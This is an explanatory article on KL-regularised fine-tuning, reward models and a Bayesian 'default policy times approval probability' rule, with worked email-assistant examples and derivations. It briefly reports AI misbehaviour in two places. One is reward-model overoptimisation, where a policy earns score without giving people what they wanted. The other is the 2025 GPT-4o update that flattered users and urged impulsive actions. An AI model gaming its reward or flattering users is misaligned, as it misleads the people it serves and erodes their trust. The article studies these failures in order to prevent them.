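# Combining a default policy with a learned probability of approval, and its relation to KL-regularised optimisation

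## Policies, reward models and the distance between policies

KL-regularised optimisation changes how an AI system behaves while keeping it close to behaviour that already works. Developers use it mainly to fine-tune language models, and robotics researchers use it too. It needs a default way of acting, usually learned by copying people, and a score that estimates how good each possible action is. A closely related method multiplies the default probability of each action by a learned probability that a human overseer would approve of it. Both methods aim to improve on copying people while avoiding the problems caused by maximising a score without restraint.

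Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that large collections of text contain many factual errors, and that a model trained to reproduce the text may reproduce the errors too. Imitation also adds new errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct. Similarly, when a robot learns from demonstrations, one error leads to the next, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, note that the robot's performance can at best match the demonstrations.

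The obvious alternative is reinforcement learning, which means defining a numerical reward for good behaviour and training the system to collect as much of it as possible. But for a task like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) warns that a simple substitute often produces behaviour that earns the reward without giving people what they wanted. Even a perfect reward would leave a second problem. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that pure reward maximisation puts all of a language model's probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few texts that tie for first place, so a model that could write many decent stories ends up writing only one or a few.

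### Policies and default policies

A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. In any one situation, the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. The model builds the reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of the reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. A reply of several hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability, and there are far too many possible replies to list, so a sum over all actions cannot be computed term by term.

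For a robot controller, the situation consists of the camera and joint-sensor readings, together with any instruction, and the action is the next movement. Amin and colleagues' robots use policies of this kind to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Movements vary continuously, so sums over actions become integrals, but the same ideas apply.

The default policy, π0, is the policy one starts from and wants to stay near. It might be a pretrained language model, one trained further on examples of good replies, or a robot controller that imitates human operators. Other names for it are the base, prior or reference policy. Calling it the default implies that its behaviour is acceptable most of the time, if not as good as one would like.

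### Reward models

People often find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it or describe it in code. Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two video clips, each one or two seconds long, they preferred. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices and used its output as the reward. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

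Such a network is a reward model: a model trained on human judgements that gives an action a score. For language models the judges compare two replies to the same prompt. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the judges' choices as well as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The scores also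 have no upper limit, whereas a probability of approval must lie between 0 and 1.

The score is only a proxy for what people value. The judgements are noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. The reward model was trained on judgements of a tiny sample of possible replies and must extrapolate to the rest. Judges also reward what they notice, which may be the tone of an answer more than its accuracy.

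OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. Tests before release had looked good, including a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the release.

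Optimisation makes errors of this kind worse. Suppose a reward model scores a million replies with random errors, so that some scores are too high and others too low. The top score is likely to be one that is too high. The harder training pushes toward high scores, the more it selects for error along with quality, and past some point the score can keep rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

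### The usual fine-tuning sequence

Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on good example replies; the result serves as the default policy. They then collect human comparisons between model-written replies and train a reward model on them, often by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally they use reinforcement learning to look for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

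expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the default. The temperature β sets the strength of this penalty. When β is zero, only reward counts, and when β is very large, the policy hardly moves from the default. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula, which one can read as an application of Bayes' rule.

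### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior.

A support desk sends 80% of its replies from templates and writes the other 20% from scratch. Customers complain about 5% of the template replies and 20% of the others. When a complaint arrives, which kind of reply caused it?

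Multiplying each share by its complaint rate gives 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for templates and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 for replies written from scratch. The sum, 0.08, is P(E), the share of all replies that draw a complaint. Dividing each product by 0.08 gives 0.5 for each. Given a complaint, the probability that the reply was written from scratch rises from 20% to 50%.

Halving both complaint rates would leave the answer unchanged, because only their ratio matters. A kind of reply that the desk never sends would have a prior of zero, and its probability would stay at zero after any complaint. Both points also hold for the posterior policy, where actions replace the kinds of reply and the overseer's approval replaces the complaint.

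### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two policies in a given situation s it is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) )

where the sum runs over all actions a. In words: draw an action from π, take the logarithm of how much more likely it is under π than under π0, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

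Suppose the default policy picks between two replies with equal probability, and a new policy picks the first 90% of the time. Then

KL(π ‖ π0) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

This number can be read as a measure of how quickly an observer who sees only the replies could tell that the new policy is producing them. Each reply from the new policy multiplies the odds in that policy's favour by about e^0.37, or 1.44, on a geometric average, so ten replies typically bring even odds to about 40 to 1.

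Small differences between policies add up over a long reply. If the new policy diverges from the default by an average of 0.01 nats at each of 200 tokens, the divergence over the whole reply is 2 nats. Summing over every possible reply is infeasible, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. They generate replies with the current policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, subtract the default's value from the current policy's, and average the results, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

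The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so the KL divergence is not a true distance. It averages over the actions of the policy named first, so KL(π ‖ π0) depends mainly on what the new policy does, and what it has stopped doing has little effect. A policy that drops the second reply and always gives the first is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, from the 50/50 default. In the opposite order the divergence would be infinite, because the default still gives a reply that the new policy never gives.

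The KL penalty uses the order KL(π ‖ π0), so it is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the default never takes, because the ratio inside the logarithm then has a zero denominator. This holds however rarely the new policy takes the action and however much reward it would bring. The new policy can therefore drop some of the default's actions, which incurs a penalty, but it cannot add new ones.

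That protection applies only to actions the default never takes, not to those it takes very rarely. Suppose the default takes some action once in a million times, and the new policy takes it once in a hundred, with the relative probabilities of all other actions unchanged. The action has become ten thousand times more common, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats. If the new policy takes it half the time, the divergence is about 6.2 nats. Language models normally give every token some probability above zero, so in practice the penalty discourages strange replies without ruling them out.

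### The penalty in practice

There is evidence that even a light penalty can help. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes training agents to operate graphical interfaces with either no penalty or a small one (β = 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter models). The training reward rose similarly in both cases. Without the penalty, though, performance on separate evaluations fell as the reward rose, and the policy's choices became much less varied.

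Other developers weaken the penalty or omit it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, recommends different strengths for different subjects and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Lambert lists several 2026 recipes that train agents without the penalty, and reports that in one of his own team's projects a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team left it out. Part of the explanation is that a program checking a mathematical answer is much harder to fool than a reward model trained on human opinions, so there is less need for the penalty.

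The penalty also doesn't correct errors in the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy by limiting how far the policy can move from π0. That seems right, and it means the choice of π0 matters a lot.

Some newer methods use a different reference policy. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures the divergence from whichever recent version of the model generated the training data, mainly to keep training stable when that version lags behind the one being updated. The formula is the same, but the reference policy now changes during training. A policy that stays within 0.1 nats of its predecessor at every update can still be far from where it began after a hundred updates.

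## Multiplying a default policy by a probability of approval

The support-desk calculation used a complaint to infer what kind of reply had caused it. The same calculation, with an overseer's approval in place of the complaint, gives a rule for improving a default policy.

### Deriving the rule

In situation s, an AI system draws an action a from its default policy π0. An overseer then either approves of the action (G = 1) or doesn't (G = 0). The approval probability g(s,a) is the probability that G = 1 given s and a. It usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, because two overseers may disagree about the same action, and one overseer may judge it differently on different days.

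The probability that the system takes action a and the overseer approves is the product

p(a, G=1 | s) = π0(a|s) × g(s,a)

Adding up these products over all actions gives the probability that the overseer approves of whatever the default policy does. This is the approval rate:

Z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) × g(s,a)

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the probability of each action given approval:

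p(a | s, G=1) = π0(a|s) × g(s,a) / Z(s)

In Bayes' rule, the default policy is the prior, the approval probability is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior. A system that chooses its actions using this posterior follows the posterior policy.

The posterior is the probability that the system took a particular action given that the overseer approved, not the probability that the action is the best one. The system chooses before the overseer has approved anything, so it acts as if it were replaying a randomly chosen occasion on which the default policy had won approval. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up a family of training methods built on this idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

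One can also sample from the posterior policy by drawing an action from the default policy, submitting it for approval, and drawing again if the overseer rejects it. The first approved action has exactly the posterior distribution. In *BRAIN*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) apply the rule to language models in this form. Their prior is a model already fine-tuned on example replies, and their likelihood is the probability that a reply is good. They note that drawing and rejecting whole replies takes a lot of computation, so they train a second model to imitate the result.

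### An email assistant

Suppose an assistant has just received an email on a user's behalf. It can draft a reply for the user to check, ask the user a question, send a reply at once, or delete the thread.

| Action | Default π0 | Approval g | π0 × g | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.5600 | 0.730 |
| Ask a question | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.1800 | 0.235 |
| Send at once | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.0270 | 0.035 |
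| Delete the thread | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 0.7672 | 1 |

Counting cases gives the same numbers. Over 10,000 such emails, the default policy drafts 7,000 replies, and the user approves of 5,600 of them. It deletes 100 threads, and the user approves of two of those deletions. In all, the user approves of 7,672 actions, of which 5,600 (73%) are drafts.

The rule multiplies each action's default probability by g/Z, so an action becomes more common if its approval probability is above the average of 0.7672 and less common if it is below. Drafting's approval probability is only slightly above average, so its probability rises only from 0.70 to 0.73. Sending at once becomes less than half as common. Deletion drops from one email in 100 to about one in 3,800.

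Drafting is still the most common action, even though the user approves of questions more often (0.9 versus 0.8), because the default policy drafts 3.5 times as often as it asks.

### Why not always take the most approved action?

An assistant that always took the action with the highest approval probability would ask a question about every email. If the numbers in the table are right, the user would approve 90% of the time, compared with 77% under the default policy and 81% under the posterior policy. The posterior policy achieves about 29% of the possible gain over the default.

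Russo gives a more extreme case. A system picks two options equally often, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of picking them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would give 50.5%, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible gain.

The case for the posterior policy is that the approval estimates may be wrong. A user who welcomes a question about one email in five may not welcome one about every email, so the estimate of 0.9 might not hold if the assistant always asked. Maximisation also depends entirely on which estimate is highest. If the approval model wrongly gave deletion a probability of 0.95, an assistant that always took the top-scoring action would delete every thread. The posterior policy would delete about 1.2% of them, which is far more than it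 should but close to the default policy's 1%.

When g is accurate, the posterior policy never has a lower approval rate than the default. The default's approval rate is its average of g, and the posterior's is the default's average of g² divided by that average, which is at least as large because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Russo shows that for a single decision, the relative improvement is exactly the squared ratio of g's standard deviation to its mean, both taken over the default policy's actions. For the email assistant, the standard deviation is 0.172 and the mean is 0.767, so the ratio is 0.224 and its square is 0.050, which matches the 5% rise in the approval rate from 0.767 to 0.806. When the overseer approves of all the default's actions about equally, conditioning barely changes the policy and gains little.

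### Special cases

**Constant approval.** If g is the same for every action, it cancels and the posterior equals the default. Only the ratios between approval probabilities matter, so in the support-desk example, a stricter user who approved of each action half as often would halve Z to 0.3836 without changing the posterior. Even if the user approves of every available action just 1% of the time, the assistant carries on with its default behaviour. A developer who wants the assistant to stop in such situations has to check Z separately, because the low approval affects Z but not the posterior.

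When every approval probability is 0 or 1, the rule acts as a filter. If the user always approves of drafts and questions and never approves of the other two actions, Z is 0.90 and the posterior is 0.778 for drafting and 0.222 for asking. Drafting is still 3.5 times as likely as asking. Developers apply such a filter when they generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train on those. If the filter rejects every action the default policy could take, Z is zero and the posterior is undefined, so the system needs a fallback.

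**Stronger and weaker updates.** One can raise the approval probability to a power before multiplying:

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) × g(s,a)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum. Maximising the KL-regularised objective gives the same formula, with β as the temperature from the KL penalty. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the formula gives the probability of each action given that two overseers, judging independently, both approve of it. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, which corresponds to approval by ten independent overseers.

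| Action | Default | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 0.70 | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.519 | 0.249 |
| Ask a question | 0.20 | 0.219 | 0.235 | 0.262 | 0.481 | 0.751 |
| Send at once | 0.09 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.013 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| Delete the thread | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

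Strengthening the rule removes the actions that overseers are unlikely to approve long before it makes the policy strongly favour one of the actions they are likely to approve. Even when ten overseers must approve, the assistant still drafts slightly more often than it asks. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches always asking, and as β grows, it returns to the default.

**Actions the default policy never takes** stay impossible, as they do under the KL penalty. If the default policy never forwards an email to a colleague, the posterior policy never does either, even if the user would approve every time. This rules out actions that nobody has vetted, including good ones.

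### The optimality variable

Control theorists used this kind of construction long before anyone applied it to language models. They usually try to steer a physical system, such as a robot arm, while keeping a total penalty as low as possible. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the link between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements could also solve certain control problems.

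Later researchers generalised the link in an approach called control as inference. They introduced a binary variable that means, roughly, "this went well", and computed which actions were likely given that it equalled 1. Toussaint (2009), in *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*, credits the idea to work from the 1980s and 1990s by Cooper, Shachter, and Dayan and Hinton, who made the variable's probability proportional to reward or utility. The approval rule has the same form, with g as the reward.

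In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov derived a similar product without a binary variable. He considered a system that moves at random between states when left alone. A controller may rescale the probabilities of these moves, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. Todorov proved that the best controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by e^(−v), where v is the lowest expected future cost from the next state, and then normalises the results. Moves with zero probability stay at zero, which suits physical systems because the laws of physics usually forbid such moves.

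Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, extended the result to whole sequences of states. The best distribution is the uncontrolled one multiplied by the exponential of minus the total cost, then rescaled. One of their examples has no costs along the way. Four blocks stand in a tower on a ring of four positions, and the uncontrolled system moves blocks at random to neighbouring positions. They computed which moves were likely given that the tower stood on the opposite side of the ring after a fixed number of moves. The first block goes left or right with equal probability, since both directions lead to the goal equally well. Here the default policy is random block-moving, and reaching the goal corresponds to approval.

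Toussaint kept the binary variable but gave it the probability e^(−cost). Multiplying these probabilities over the steps of a movement adds up the costs in the exponent, so the most probable movement, given that the variable equals 1 at every step, is the one with the lowest total cost. Toussaint tested the algorithm on a simulated humanoid robot that had to reach a target around an obstacle without losing its balance. In one set of trials, the algorithm took 3.2 to 3.6 seconds on average, depending on its settings, while a standard method took 6.0 seconds to reach the same cost.

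Levine's tutorial brought these strands together. Its optimality variable O has the probability

p(O=1 | s,a) = e^(r(s,a))

where r is the reward. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the reward can't exceed zero, but if rewards have a maximum, one can subtract it from all of them without changing the posterior. Setting r = ln g turns this formula into the approval rule, and ln g is never above zero. Levine admits that the exponential may at first look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", and it isn't the only option. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), which studies exploration in changing environments, uses an S-shaped function of the reward that always lies between 0 and 1. The exponential remains standard, though, and *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026) starts from it in deriving a new robot-control algorithm.

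### The action prior

Control as inference also requires a prior over actions. Levine assumes a uniform prior, which treats every action as equally likely before accounting for reward. With a uniform prior, the email assistant would draft with probability 0.396, ask with probability 0.446, send at once with probability 0.149 and delete with probability 0.010. It would delete about one thread in 100, compared with one in 3,800 if the prior were its own default policy.

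Levine notes that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because one can move any other prior into the reward by adding ln π0(a|s) to it. Deletion would then have a reward of ln 0.02 + ln 0.01, or about −8.5, and drafting would have about −0.6, which gives the same posterior as before. However, the default policy usually comes from imitating a large amount of behaviour, whereas the approval model learns from a much smaller number of judgements. With a uniform prior and no ln π0 term in the reward, the approval model would have to rule out bad actions by itself. For a language model, it would have to reject vast numbers of strings unlike anything an overseer had ever judged, because almost every possible string of 200 tokens is gibberish.

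### Approval as an observable event

In most of this literature, nobody observes the optimality variable. Researchers set it to 1 because the mathematics then produces good actions. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* calls these assigned values "artificial observations", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the framework's inference as "computation, not statistical inference". Subtracting 3 from every reward divides the probability of optimality by about 20, and no experiment could show which version was right.

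Overseers give or withhold approval, so a developer can check the model's predictions against their decisions. Overseers should approve about 80% of the actions to which the model assigns an approval probability of 0.8. The developer can also estimate Z by running the default policy and measuring the fraction of its actions that are approved. If the email assistant's approval model is accurate, about 73% of the approved actions in the log should be drafts. These checks only test whether the model predicts approval, so they don't rule out a user approving a reply that contains a mistake.

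The difference also matters when rewards are random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of −1, while another gives 0 or −2 with equal probability, so both average −1. The probability of optimality is e^(−1), or 0.368, for the first action and the average of 1 and 0.135, or 0.568, for the second. If the two actions have equal prior probability, conditioning on optimality gives the second a probability of 61%. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning compares average rewards, so it would give the two actions equal probability. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses a one-step example of this kind to distinguish it from the optimality-variable method.

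This preference for gambles is a side effect of the exponential when we use rewards, but the same arithmetic is correct for approval. If a user approves of an action every time on good days and 13.5% of the time on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally common, the overall approval probability is 0.568. The user therefore approves of that action more often than of one with a steady approval probability of 0.368.

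## Why KL-regularised optimisation has the same solution

The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is the default policy multiplied by a function of the reward and then rescaled. For one choice of reward and temperature, it is exactly the posterior policy, even though the objective is defined without an overseer's approval or Bayes' rule.

### The derivation

For a policy π in situation s, the objective is

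J(π) = Σ π(a|s) × r(s,a) − β × Σ π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) )

where β is greater than zero. Both sums are averages over actions drawn from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(a|s) × [ ln( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) − r(s,a)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the bracket is the logarithm of a single ratio:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / ( π0(a|s) × e^(r(s,a)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the product π0 × e^(r/β) doesn't usually add up to 1 over the actions, so it isn't a policy. Dividing it by its sum, W(s), turns it into one:

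W(s) = Σ π0(a|s) × e^(r(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) × e^(r(s,a)/β) / W(s)

Replacing the product with W × π*, and moving ln W outside the sum, gives

J(π) = β × ln W(s) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximiser, and the maximum value is β ln W.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove the result in much the same way, and note that a 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences had given the formula without a derivation. The result has become a standard starting point. Zhang, for example, restates it as a lemma and builds a training method on it.

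The last equation also applies to policies that can't match π* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that within any restricted set of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, the policy with the highest objective is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*. Training is therefore an attempt to get close to π*.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with calculus. It differentiates the objective with respect to each action's probability, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1. At the maximum, r − β ln(π/π0) must be the same for every action. If it were higher for asking a question than for drafting a reply, shifting a little probability from drafting to asking would raise the objective.

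### Recovering the posterior policy

Now let the reward be the logarithm of the approval probability, r = ln g, and set β = 1. Then e^(r/β) is simply g, the sum W is the approval rate Z, and π* is the posterior policy. The objective becomes

J(π) = ln Z(s) − KL(π ‖ posterior)

and its highest value is ln Z. For the email assistant, Z is 0.7672, so no policy can score above ln 0.7672, or −0.265.

| Policy | Expected ln g | KL from default | Objective |
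|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | −0.231 | 0.034 | −0.265 |
| Default, unchanged | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always draft a reply | −0.223 | 0.357 | −0.580 |
| Always ask a question | −0.105 | 1.609 | −1.715 |

Always asking has the best reward but the worst total. The default asks about only one email in five, so always asking incurs a KL penalty of ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Each policy's total is below the maximum of −0.265 by exactly its KL divergence from the posterior, which is 0.060 nats for the unchanged default and 1.450 nats for always asking.

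The same equation gives the exact gain in expected reward. Applying it to the default and to π*, and subtracting one result from the other, gives

gain in expected reward = β × [ KL(π* ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π*) ]

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, derives this formula and uses it to calculate the most reward any fine-tuning method could gain for a given divergence from the default. For the email assistant, the two divergences are 0.034 and 0.060. Their sum, 0.094, matches the rise in expected ln g from −0.325 to −0.231.

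### A penalty and a limit

A developer can also limit the KL divergence instead of subtracting a penalty for it, by maximising expected reward among the policies whose KL divergence from the default is at most ε. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that the two problems have the same family of solutions. With a limit, though, the developer chooses ε, and that choice determines β, which becomes a Lagrange multiplier. It measures how much expected reward would rise, per nat, if the limit were loosened slightly.

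That value of β depends on the rewards. Suppose the limit is 0.071 nats and the reward is ln g. For the email in the table, the solution has β = 0.5. For another email, suppose the default policy drafts half the time and asks half the time, with approval probabilities of 0.8 for drafting and 0.9 for asking. The same limit then gives a β of about 0.15, and the assistant asks 69% of the time. Under a penalty with β fixed at 0.5, it would ask only 56% of the time, and the divergence would be 0.007 nats.

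A penalty moves the policy very little when there is little to gain, whereas a limit on the divergence for each email lets the policy move as far as the limit allows for even a tiny improvement. A limit on the average divergence over many emails is a compromise. It gives a single β for all of them and allows larger changes where they bring more reward.

Doubling every reward doesn't change the solution under a limit, because β doubles too. Under a penalty with a fixed β, it has the same effect as halving β. A limit has no effect if it is loose enough. For example, any limit above 1.609 nats lets the assistant in the table always ask.

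The posterior policy is the solution to a penalty problem with β = 1, so it has no fixed divergence from the default.

### What the Bayesian reading fixes

The formula for π* depends on the reward only through r/β, so rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 0.1 give the same policy as rewards of 0 and 10 with β = 1. Someone who starts from a reward model therefore has to choose β by trial and error. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

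An approval probability g fixes the scale of the reward ln g. If g is 0.8, overseers approve 80% of the time, and doubling ln g would change that rate to 64%. Conditioning on one approval sets β to 1. A raw reward score has no such scale until someone decides how to convert it into a probability.

The difference is easy to see when approval is certain or impossible, as with the earlier user who approves of every draft and question and of nothing else, so that Z is 0.90. Using ln g as the reward gives 0 for approved actions and minus infinity for the others, so the resulting policy takes only approved actions. Many developers instead use a raw reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 1, this multiplies the odds of an approved action by e, from 9 to about 24.5, so the user would still reject 4% of actions.

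Dymetman shows that optimising raw binary rewards gives the filtered policy only in the limit as β approaches zero. He suggests choosing the desired success rate and calculating β from it. Here, a rate of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, which is 111 times the default policy's odds, so e^(1/β) must be 111 and β about 0.21.

### Distribution collapse

Korbak and colleagues call it distribution collapse when β is zero and the policy produces only the top-scoring outputs. They cite reports that models trained to maximise reward produced less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

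They distinguish collapse from a faulty reward and from too little exploration, because collapse would occur even with a perfect reward and a training process that tried every possible text. Their remedy is the KL penalty, since for any β above zero and any finite rewards, π* gives some probability to everything the default policy might produce.

However, that probability can be tiny. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A training algorithm that reached such a target perfectly would produce a policy with almost no variety, so the objective would be at fault.

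Outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the default policy, whatever the value of β. If the default policy produces one correct proof 99 times as often as another, so does π*. To get more variety, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good outputs that the default policy rarely produces. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behaviour after seeing a correct answer, can preserve less variety than KL-regularised reinforcement learning. In a test with two equally rewarded groups of actions, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation settled on one at every penalty strength.

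A low β can also cause collapse when a network can't represent the target. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which are correct and earn a reward of 1. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the default's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. The filtered policy would score higher than both, but if only these two were available, the objective would favour the repetitive one for any β below about 0.064, because the extra five percentage points of correctness would then outweigh its larger KL penalty.

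*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, treating the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. It proposes instead dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards even without a penalty. On this evidence, KL-regularised training avoids collapse only when β is large enough compared with the differences in reward.

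### KL-regularised training as variational inference

Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute exactly, such as one over all of a language model's possible replies. It searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to the posterior, usually in KL divergence. KL-regularised training does the same thing, where the family is the set of distributions the network can produce under different parameter settings.

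Korbak and colleagues derive this from the approval event. The logarithm of the approval rate is

ln Z = ln Σ π(a|s) × [ π0(a|s) × g(s,a) / π(a|s) ]

for any policy π that gives some probability to every action the default might take, because the two π terms cancel. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

ln Z ≥ Σ π(a|s) × ln( π0(a|s) × g(s,a) / π(a|s) ) = expected ln g − KL(π ‖ π0)

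The right-hand side is the KL-regularised objective with β = 1. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and here the evidence is the overseer's approval. The KL penalty follows from the derivation and does not have to be added to reward maximisation as an extra safeguard.

Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to separate defining the target, the distribution of behaviour one wants, from approximating it. One can approximate it by training a network or by sampling from the default and discarding unacceptable results. In their example, a dialogue system must never swear but should otherwise behave normally. The target is π0(x) × b(x), rescaled, where b(x) is 1 if the text x contains no swear words and 0 otherwise. (The paper swaps the 1 and the 0, which would define a system that always swears.) If the finished system still swears, the approximation is at fault. If it avoids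 swear words but insults people in other ways, the target is wrong, and better training won't help.

The separation lets a developer sample from a proposed target and inspect the results before training. Levine describes a similar advantage of probabilistic models in general: once someone has written down the model and posed the question, the objectives for learning and inference follow automatically.

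### Is it really inference?

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the KL term leads to collapse, while a method called Generative Distributional Control works well without maximising any reward. That method minimises the KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(target ‖ π), which averages over the target's outputs and so isn't an expected reward under π. They conclude that approximating a target explains the success of KL-regularised training, and that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

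Korbak (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the penalty can be folded into the reward by using r + β ln(π0/π), but this new reward depends on the policy and changes as the policy learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action doesn't depend on how likely the policy was to take it.

These arguments show that the Bayesian description is useful, but because the two descriptions are equivalent, one could equally call the inference a redescription of penalised reward maximisation. It is more than that when r is ln g, because a developer can then check the posterior against the overseer's actual approvals. If r is a raw score, there is no observed event to check it against, so Fan calls e^(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a Gibbs posterior, a generalised Bayesian update in which a score replaces the likelihood.

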